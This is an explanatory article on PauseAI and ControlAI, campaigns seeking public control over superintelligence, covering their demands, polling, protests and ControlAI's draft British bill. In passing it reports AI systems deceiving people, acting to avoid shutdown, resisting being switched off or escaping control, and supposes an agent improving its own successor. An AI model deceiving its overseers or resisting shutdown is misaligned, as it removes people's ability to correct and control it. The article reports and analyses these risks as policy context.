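# PauseAI and ControlAI: campaigns for democratic control over superintelligence

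## The two groups and their claim that the public must decide

PauseAI and ControlAI are campaign groups that want the public and its elected legislators, rather than AI companies, to decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all tasks. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It is a volunteer movement with national chapters and is best known for its protests. According to its *About Us* page, it aims to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) until it is proven safe and can be kept "under democratic control".

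ControlAI, led by Andrea Miotti, works mainly by briefing legislators in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. Its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". This definition is based on power instead of the usual criterion, skill, so it would not cover a system that outperformed people on every exam but lacked the means to overcome a state.

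PauseAI asks for a pause, which would halt the training of more powerful general AI systems until stated conditions are met. ControlAI asks for a prohibition, a legal ban on building superintelligence that need not stop other AI development. A pause would stop the next large training run even if the model fell well short of superintelligence, while a prohibition would allow that run unless the law also covered the steps that lead to superintelligence, as ControlAI's draft law tries to do.

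The two demands also differ in what would end them. Meindertsma told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024) that a pause could end only once people agree that developers can continue safely enough and agree on who will own and control the AI. ControlAI wants states to prevent superintelligence "from being created by anyone, anywhere", but some of its allies would let a ban end under certain conditions. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who endorses the campaign, argued for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He had already signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and the public consents. A prohibition with those conditions works much like a pause that applies only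 to superintelligence.

Despite these differences, both groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it.

### The letter of March 2023

Two months before Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and stated, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. By the institute's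 count, the letter eventually received 31,810 signatures.

The signatories were less clear about who should decide instead. They asked the labs to pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No lab paused, and six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that many corporate leaders had privately wanted to but that competition kept them from pausing.

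Meindertsma replaced the demand for a six-month pause with one for a pause lasting as long as safety requires, and he wanted "politicians, democratic societies" to decide when to resume.

### The argument

ControlAI holds that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to contain or control it, and that its development anywhere could cause human extinction. Browne, writing for RUSI, compares it with nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance today. Much of the case depends on these claims about danger, so someone who expects engineers to find a reliable method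 of control, or who thinks superintelligence is many decades away, can accept the rest of the argument and still see no need for a ban now.

The groups reason that if the danger falls on everyone, everyone should have a say in it. This moral principle cannot cover every risk. Greenberg objected that a flashlight is not provably safe either, since someone could kill with it, and Meindertsma admitted to Clearer Thinking that he did not know where to set the threshold for safety. He argued more persuasively that a society can lift a pause whenever it likes, whereas superhuman intelligence would be "a very, very irreversible thing". A company that builds it would therefore be making a permanent choice for people who had no say.

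The groups doubt that a company would choose well, because companies are racing each other and a firm that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on, whatever its managers believe. Tegmark's account of executives who wanted to pause but could not fits this. Browne is harsher, accusing chief executives who once acknowledged the extinction risk of now preferring "to cloud the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation". The argument needs only the competitive incentive, so it does not depend on this accusation.

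Legislatures can bind every company in a country at once, and voters can remove legislators. Because legislatures cannot bind companies abroad, both groups want an international agreement. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to support a global ban.

### Objections and replies

Legislators know little about superintelligence, and critics can cite ControlAI itself on this point: "Most lawmakers have never heard about superintelligent AI or its risks." OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American federal law, raises a milder version of the same concern. It warns that policymakers have limited visibility into recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and recommends that a government evaluator take on new duties only as it gains staff and skill.

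Meindertsma proposes that mathematicians and safety researchers write the standard and that society decide whether to go on. That seems right as far as it goes, because how likely a system is to escape control is a technical question, while how much risk to accept for the sake of the benefits is not. ControlAI's answer is to brief legislators, which is weaker because a legislator who first hears of superintelligence from a group that wants to ban it has heard only one side.

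There is some evidence on whether knowledge of AI changes people's minds. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), produced for the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and scored them on what they knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 79% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This gives the campaigners some support, but the gap is partly a result of how the survey measured knowledge. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, which is itself a reason to worry.

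Demanding a ban also seems to decide the question before the public has been asked. Greenberg raised a related complaint on behalf of company founders, who would face uncertainty because nobody has said what would end the pause. Meindertsma conceded that the proposal was "a bit vague" and said he was not convinced that anyone can build a provably safe AI. If nobody can, a pause until AI is provably safe would amount to a permanent ban.

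He replies that the choice stays open, because society can press play again. Similarly, a parliament can repeal a ban that an earlier one passed, though a state would find it harder to leave a treaty. But if AI at the level of human experts would have found cures for diseases, a later decision to resume would come too late for people who died waiting. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop such AI.

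National borders also create two problems for a democratic decision on superintelligence. The first is that one country's decision does not bind its rivals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resists a slowdown out of concern that China would gain the advantage. The second is that if a few powerful states impose a ban on the rest, they bind billions of people who never voted for it. Browne's answer to both is that all governments should be able to agree out of self-interest, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This holds only for governments that accept the premise, and one that expects to control its own superintelligence has a reason to build it in secret. On the lack of consent, the campaigners can fairly reply that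 the present arrangement is worse, since a handful of companies now decide for the whole world.

The last worry is the power that a pause would give the state. "Effective accelerationists", a loose online movement for faster AI development, argue that it is safer for everybody to have their own AI because that spreads power out. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that a world with many superintelligences would be extremely unstable. One owner could use theirs to seize land or disable the others, and he fears that only one would be left. He added that accelerationists should themselves support a pause, since one of its purposes is to work out how to distribute the power. This is a reasonable case against giving everybody a superintelligence, but it does not cover the power that a government gains when it decides who may train a large model and inspects those who try. ControlAI's wording limits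 the danger somewhat, because a ban on "anyone, anywhere" would also stop governments from building superintelligence themselves.

### What the companies propose

The leading companies no longer claim the decision for themselves, at least in general terms. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that choices about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should go through democratic processes. Its detailed proposal is more modest, and would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal rules would also override state laws on the same risks.

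Under OpenAI's plan, the public sets the rules and the company makes each release decision. The mandatory test comes just before release, when the model already exists. PauseAI and ControlAI worry about building the model in the first place. If a system can escape its developer's control, a test at that point may come too late.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved closer to the campaigners. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for the government to have the power to block risky training, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, and the remaining dispute is mostly about the burden of proof. Amodei would let training continue unless the government finds a reason to stop it, whereas PauseAI wants it stopped until society finds good reason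 to continue.

### What the polls measure

Americans are uneasy about AI, and on that the polls agree. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data in November 2026. Roser used only surveys with random samples, because polls of volunteers who sign up online can go badly wrong. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five:

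- The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer.
- Quinnipiac University reached 1,397 adults by telephone in March. 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% the reverse.
- Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post, surveyed 2,545 adults in October. 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".
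- Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May, and only 9% gave a positive view.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

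Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The campaigns' argument is mostly about the second danger.

Most people support a pause in AI development when asked about it on its own, but only a minority choose it when a slowdown is also an option. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on pace, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A year earlier, when Bryson Gillette let people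 rate each policy separately, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both.

The same survey nearly separates support for a permanent ban from support for a conditional one. In it, 30% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About a third would allow it only after it is confirmed that people can control it and make it safe, and 16% were content with normal business development or the fastest possible. PauseAI's conditional position therefore has majority support if one counts those who would never allow development, but an unconditional ban does not.

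Other polls show higher support, but their wording makes them hard to use. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that contains both a pause and a ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show which measure people wanted. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but this doesn't show what they think of governments building it. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported that voters it polled in June chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative it offered.

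ControlAI paid for a YouGov poll in Britain, which TIME reported in February 2025. In it, 87% backed a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% backed outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. A majority therefore supported something like ControlAI's ban, but ControlAI had a stake in the answer, and YouGov surveys a panel of people who signed up, the kind of sample Roser left out.

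The polls also do not settle who should decide. Bryson Gillette's respondents ranked technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, none of which is an elected body. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), published by Fox News in December 2025, reported that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle AI well.

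## PauseAI's demands and protests

Before he turned to AI, Joep Meindertsma co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve the public in decision-making, and ran a Dutch software firm called Ontola. In 2023, after several years of reading about AI safety, he put his job on hold and began recruiting volunteers through an online chat server.

PauseAI counts a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May 2023 as its first public action. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak there that day. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that seven people turned up, and that a journalist talked with them for half an hour and wrote about them for Politico. PauseAI's list of past protests includes two that began earlier, at Google DeepMind in London on 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

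### Organisation and money

PauseAI became a Dutch foundation with charity status on 13 February 2024. Meindertsma now chairs its three-member board. The chief executive is Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years and then built up the French chapter. By mid-2026 the organisation counted more than fifteen national groups. They run their own campaigns but sign a common charter, and the international body can withdraw their right to use the name. But PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is fully independent and works with the other groups only informally, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review of the British chapter's work.

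The PauseAI federation is small. By its own account, it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. In mid-2026 its leaders said they had money only until October and needed about $300,000 a year to survive. The British chapter costs around £100,000 a year, and the international body could fund it only until the end of June 2026. In a discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's organiser counted about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably come to events.

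### The proposal

PauseAI proposes an international treaty and has revised the proposal several times. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", the same limit as in the open letter of March 2023. PauseAI (2025) asked instead for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Most of the clauses under this demand stayed the same.

In the 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal, national leaders would agree on the treaty at a summit, and every member of the United Nations would sign it. By February 2025, three AI summits had produced nothing binding, and PauseAI called for a new way of making treaties. The process would have to be fast, involve both the United States and China, win support from all countries and leave no single country with a veto. PauseAI did not describe a procedure that could meet all these requirements.

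The treaty would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's approval before releasing a model or training one above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as an example. This threshold is very low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and it would cover far more developers than the handful of companies at the frontier.

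A stricter rule covers general AI models that meet any one of three tests. In the 2025 version, nobody could train a model unless its safety could be guaranteed if it

- had more than 10¹² parameters,
- used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) in training, or
- was likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

The third test replaced the phrase "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so PauseAI had kept the threshold at GPT-4's level without naming the model. The rule would not cover narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images.

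A halt at GPT-4's level would have stopped the next generation of models in 2023, but in December 2026 GPT-4 is several generations behind, and the same limit would forbid developers to train anything close to the products that people already use. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that models already in use would stay legal, so a company could keep selling a powerful model but could not train a weaker one to replace it. The exam-score criterion also covers more models each year, because better methods let small models reach scores that once required a huge one. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance in PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* that the ban would cover "only the largest, general models". The 2025 definitions would have amounted to a rollback, not the freeze at today's frontier that a pause on "the most powerful" systems suggests.

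PauseAI would allow development to resume only with provably safe AI under democratic control, and it accepts that the pause would be permanent if nobody can make AI safe. PauseAI (2026) added a veto that would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a safe superhuman system, or object to the instructions and values its developers give it. The British chapter argues in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the veto would let countries that fear exclusion bargain for a share of the benefits, and let democracies resist an authoritarian state that planned to use AI against its own people.

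The same review describes an agency that would control any superhuman AI before deployment and could use it to enforce the agreement. This would give one body the kind of power that the campaign fears a company could have. In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI itself objected to centralising AI development in one organisation because that creates a single point of failure. The coalition veto limits how the agency could deploy the system, but it would do little if the agency ignored it.

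PauseAI also expects that training a dangerous model will one day cost only a few thousand dollars. It suggests responding at that point with limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving computer chips. An earlier version of the proposal compared the publishing limits with existing bans on illegal pornography, while the 2026 version compares them with restrictions on dangerous biology research. The restrictions would affect university computer scientists and chip designers as well as AI companies.

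### How protest should lead to a treaty

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* holds that experts and the public are already worried, but that politicians do not act because they know too little about the danger or fear that their country would lose ground to others. PauseAI expects protests to draw journalists, whose coverage makes more people aware and brings in recruits. Volunteers then write to their representatives and ask to meet them. PauseAI's guide for organisers says that even a one-person protest can have a big impact if the media take notice.

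Meindertsma has said that he spent far more time on emails and meetings than on protests, and that most of PauseAI's results came from this lobbying. The protests are meant to show politicians that voters care. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI has since given supporters a tool for sending a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. The tool assumes that the number of emails politicians receive matters more to them than how well the emails are written.

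PauseAI argues that AI development could also be paused without a treaty, because the whole industry would have to pause if any one of three companies stopped. Nvidia designs almost all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines that TSMC needs. In December 2025, PauseAI called a protest in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence.

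The British chapter's campaign against Google DeepMind comes closest to showing the whole sequence. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside the company's London office over what it called broken safety commitments. In August more than 60 British politicians signed the chapter's open letter, and TIME established that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. *One year of PauseAI UK* presents this as a notable sequel to the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Google, but the company may have had other reasons, and giving a government tester early access is much less than a pause.

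### The main protests

The protesters of spring 2023 wanted governments to hold a summit on pausing AI. Britain held an AI Safety Summit that autumn, though not to agree a pause, and PauseAI protested outside it at Bletchley Park on 1 November. That protest was probably tiny, since Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking around the end of 2023 that the largest so far had drawn "maybe 20 people". On 12 February 2024, PauseAI gathered at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to demand a pause, under the joint banner "PauseAI / No AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.

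On 13 May 2024, a week before the next summit, in Seoul, PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries. In *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, Gordon (2024) reported for TIME that the protesters wanted governments to regulate AI companies and freeze the development of new cutting-edge models. In London, they stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

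On 23 February 2026 PauseAI demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels and asked the EU to open negotiations for a global treaty. About eighty organisers from fifteen countries were in the city for PauseAI's training conference. Later that month around 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march the largest protest ever solely about the risks of AI. Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm that AI already does, helped organise it and brought roughly half of the marchers.

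In September 2026 the heads of large AI companies warned publicly about superintelligence, and PauseAI held a rally in Berlin for slower development. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* described the rally as one of the first of its kind in Germany, under a headline about why so few people protest despite worry about AI. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning of human extinction. According to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, the PauseAI volunteer Laiba Rehman responded by helping to organise an emergency protest that called on the government to act.

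A few dozen people also marched in San Francisco that month, from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall. They wanted officials there to declare an emergency over AI. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, does not name an organiser, so this march should not be counted as PauseAI's.

### Small crowds and the example of modified crops

These crowds are very small compared with the majorities who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the British chapter says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would take almost seven years to grow from a march of 300 to the march of a million people in the chapter's plans, which is longer than the campaign thinks it has. Its organiser put the chance of reaching even 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20% with current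 funding.

PauseAI is counting on a shock, such as a serious accident, to bring in large numbers of people who need an organisation to join. September 2026 was a mild test of this idea. There was a prominent resignation and AI companies issued public warnings, but the crowds in Berlin and San Francisco stayed small.

Attention to protests may also fade. Meindertsma had noticed by early 2024 that journalists covered the first protests well but ignored several later ones. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI conference, describes the protest there as good for solidarity among volunteers but says it drew limited outside attention.

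The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s offers AI campaigners some encouragement. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of that campaign based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, found no protests involving tens of thousands of people. Small groups still won wide coverage, for example by taking over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and from 1999 to 2002 Europe in effect stopped approving new GM crops.

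It is hard to say how much of this the protests achieved, because mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had frightened the public in the same years, and Green parties sat in several governments. One campaign, picked because it succeeded, also cannot show how often protest works. Shoppers gained little from GM food, whereas many people find AI useful. A single European country could also ban a crop on its own, while PauseAI needs rival powers to act together. The author, who had taken part in AI protests, concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because no politicians in power supported one. That obstacle is a little smaller now that Sanders and Casar have put a pause into a bill in Congress.

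The GM campaigners also broke the law by destroying crops in the field, often in secret. This raised the cost of experiments and contributed to a fall in European field trials from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. PauseAI forbids such tactics, so the precedent supports its methods less than it first appears to. The campaign's success also does not mean that it was right. In the discussion of the study, the author accepted the scientific consensus that GM food is safe.

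### Polarisation and the people inside the labs

Protests can cause a concern shared across parties to become associated with one side. Welborn's post on the conservative site HotAir already describes the San Francisco march as the latest in a line of "mass hysteria events" promoted by the left. PauseAI tries to avoid this by keeping to a single issue and using politically neutral language, and it tells its members to be reasonable and not to compete over who is most against AI. The post *The International PauseAI Protest* concedes that it is uncertain whether such protests make useful regulation more acceptable.

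Working with other movements brings in more people but makes it harder to stay neutral. *Go Mobilize* doubted that people worried about extinction could work with those worried about present harms such as biased algorithms, who often distrust them. Both groups joined the London march, so they can at least protest together.

Confrontation might also alienate the many employees of AI companies who share PauseAI's fears. *Go Mobilize* notes that the GM protesters had no such allies inside Monsanto to lose. Mistakes make this risk worse. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore admitted that her messaging for one protest had confused OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of purpose, with its usage policy. The error made the company's breach look much more serious than it was, and OpenAI's staff were the most likely to notice.

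Elmore has also given up on debating effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the work on AI safety. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she told readers of their online forum that they were the hardest people to convince because they were the most invested in a "broken narrative", in which Anthropic, for example, wishes it did not have to build AI. She expected a shift in public feeling, not debate, to change their minds. Even if the same is true of lab staff, relying on such a shift offers little to an engineer who already agrees with her and wants to know how to help. Coxon's resignation suggests that protests have not silenced dissent inside the labs, though nothing indicates that the protests caused the resignation.

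### Non-violence

People who believe a company may soon kill everyone might conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) describes a case that came close to this. OpenAI had reportedly locked down its offices after threats from a person linked to Stop AI, a more radical group. Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and alerted the authorities and AI companies.

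PauseAI had co-organised a protest with the same man in 2024. PauseAI US replied that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". According to PauseAI, the split happened because its leaders would not let Stop AI's eventual founders take illegal direct action. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, and in February 2025 police arrested three of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

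Under PauseAI's code of conduct, protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law, cooperate with the police and report threatening behaviour. The code is a reasonable safeguard at a protest, where organisers can see who is breaking it, but they cannot enforce it against someone who hears the warnings of extinction and acts alone. PauseAI can only argue with such a person, and its code includes a practical argument that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message".

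## ControlAI's plan and its draft law against superintelligence

In October 2024 ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In May 2026 the group followed it with a draft British law that would enact part of the plan.

The plan has three phases. In the first, Phase 0 (Safety), each country would immediately pass laws that bar developers from building AIs that improve other AIs, or systems able to escape the environment they run in. Developers could build only systems whose behaviour they can bound and predict, and they would need a licence to train large models. One reason for these rules is that nobody can yet say precisely what a future AI system will be able to do, a problem Miotti discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

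ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a separate brief for legislators, proposes requiring developers to have a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. PauseAI's 2025 proposal uses the same threshold for a ban, whereas ControlAI would license a developer that presents a detailed plan for managing the risks, including a way to shut the system down.

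Data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, about the speed of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, would also need a licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A data centre just under the limit would take more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could not avoid the training licence by using one small site, though it might try to combine many. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third type of licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

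The brief's prohibitions cover models of every size. The prohibition on escape is broad, because the regulator could stop a system from reaching outside networks even when its developer had authorised the access. This might affect agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that browse the web for users, depending on what the regulator considered unsafe.

Phase 1, Stability, would create international institutions to keep these rules from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development. One of them is GUARD, a joint laboratory. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a reader compared GUARD to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that the industry might accept it more readily if it could sell shares and subscriptions. Those sales would expose GUARD to some of the commercial pressure that ControlAI wants to remove.

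In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could build "transformative AI under human control". ControlAI therefore does not intend Phase 0 to stop advanced AI permanently.

### The draft bill

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition in Sobel's version, which differs from the May draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The firm also reports that Sobel's version kept the criminal offences and the duty to seek a treaty.

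The May draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, listed as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft does not make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four or only one. If one is enough, a program that helped criminals evade the police while they shut down the power grid might qualify, even though it would be far less capable than an AI that could overcome a state.

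Other proposals define superintelligence differently. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the American bill from Sanders and Casar covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It could therefore ban a brilliant but harmless system that the British draft bill would allow. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel has also argued for, requires that a system be able to act "autonomously" to meet its definition. The British draft bill has no such condition, so it could cover a powerful tool that only works under human direction.

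To stop superintelligence before anyone finishes it, the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What the draft names | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute, meaning chips and systems designed mainly for AI work | Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates must record who gets it, how much and for what purpose |
| Skill | Breaking into networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology such as weapons | Developers must take precautions against making AI better at it |
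| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Nobody may pursue it |

Unlike ControlAI's brief on licences, the draft sets no compute threshold. The government would track where chips go, but criminal liability would depend on what an AI system can do and how developers made it.

Under the draft law, anyone who intentionally or recklessly works to develop superintelligence commits an offence, as does anyone who deploys or operates one. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with a further daily fine if the offence continues. The court would also have to order that the models, data and hardware involved be forfeited and normally destroyed. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence, including an employee, counts as having committed it unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could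 not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

The Home Secretary could also act before any trial. A suspension notice would order a person to stop an activity that probably breaks the law and adds to the risk of superintelligence. An emergency direction could order a company to stop an activity even if it has broken no rule, provided one of its systems is approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill. Emergency directions would last at most six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing one. Suspension notices would have no maximum length, and the Home Secretary would not have to report them to Parliament. The draft gives companies no right of appeal against either, so they could challenge them only by asking a court for judicial review.

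### How the bill would treat a hacking agent

Suppose a London laboratory trains an agent that gets better at breaking into computer networks, then uses that agent to improve its next model.

Section 5 counts breaking into networks as a precursor skill if the AI can do it "independently". An agent still acts independently if an engineer chooses the target and lets it work out how to get in, because the agent controls the steps that matter. The improvement must also be "material", which under section 13 means that an expert in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase.

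The legal consequences depend on why the agent improved. If the laboratory trained it to hack better, section 7 treats the training as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence. The engineers could face life imprisonment, and the prosecution would not need to show that anyone wanted to build a superintelligence. The engineers could not argue in their defence that they meant to help companies find weaknesses in their own networks, because the draft excludes any defence based on intended benefits.

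If the agent learned to hack as a side effect of learning to program, the question is whether the laboratory was reckless. Section 8 presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever a precursor skill has materially improved. The prosecution would still have to show that the laboratory gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

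Section 13 could make recklessness easy to prove. It requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions, including filtering training data, avoiding rewards for dangerous behaviour and managing related abilities that might carry over, as programming does to hacking. Breaking these rules is itself an offence, punishable by a fine. If the breach is connected with the risk, it also proves recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A laboratory that follows the rules is less likely to be found reckless, but it still could be, because the court must also consider whether it ignored warnings or test results. This could discourage testing, which the draft tries to prevent by reducing the liability of companies that report their own accidents.

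Using the agent to improve the next model could breach section 14, which bans automated AI research with the same penalties as building superintelligence. The ban applies whether or not the new model turns out better, but only if the agent shapes the goals, designs or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage. The draft does not say how careful the person's review must be. For precursor skills, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for automated research, so a company might try to comply by having someone click "approve" at every stage.

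According to Pinsent Masons, disclosures by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute show that models have taken increasingly sophisticated actions that nobody prompted, and that in one case an AI tool used deception to reach its objective. Financial regulators have since warned that frontier AI threatens the security of organisations' systems.

The ban on automated research could also cover everyday work. A researcher who gives an agent a research task has approved the goal but perhaps not the methods, so whether this work would be legal in Britain under the draft would depend on what counts as a "material stage".

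The bill could therefore affect ordinary work at AI companies as soon as it came into force, three months after becoming law. Companies could keep selling existing models, including ones that hack well, unless a model met the definition of superintelligence, but they could not set out to make the next model better at hacking. The bill is closer than PauseAI's thresholds to a freeze at today's frontier.

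### Who decides under the bill

Parliament would ban superintelligence but leave the Home Secretary to decide much of what the ban means in practice. The minister would write the precautions, set the fine for breaking them and choose which suppliers to regulate, and could also add new precursors. Adding a skill would require a vote in Parliament. Most other regulations, including the precautions, would take effect unless Parliament voted them down. The Home Secretary would first have to publish the evidence for the precautions and explain why they go no further than necessary, and would have to review that assessment at least every six months.

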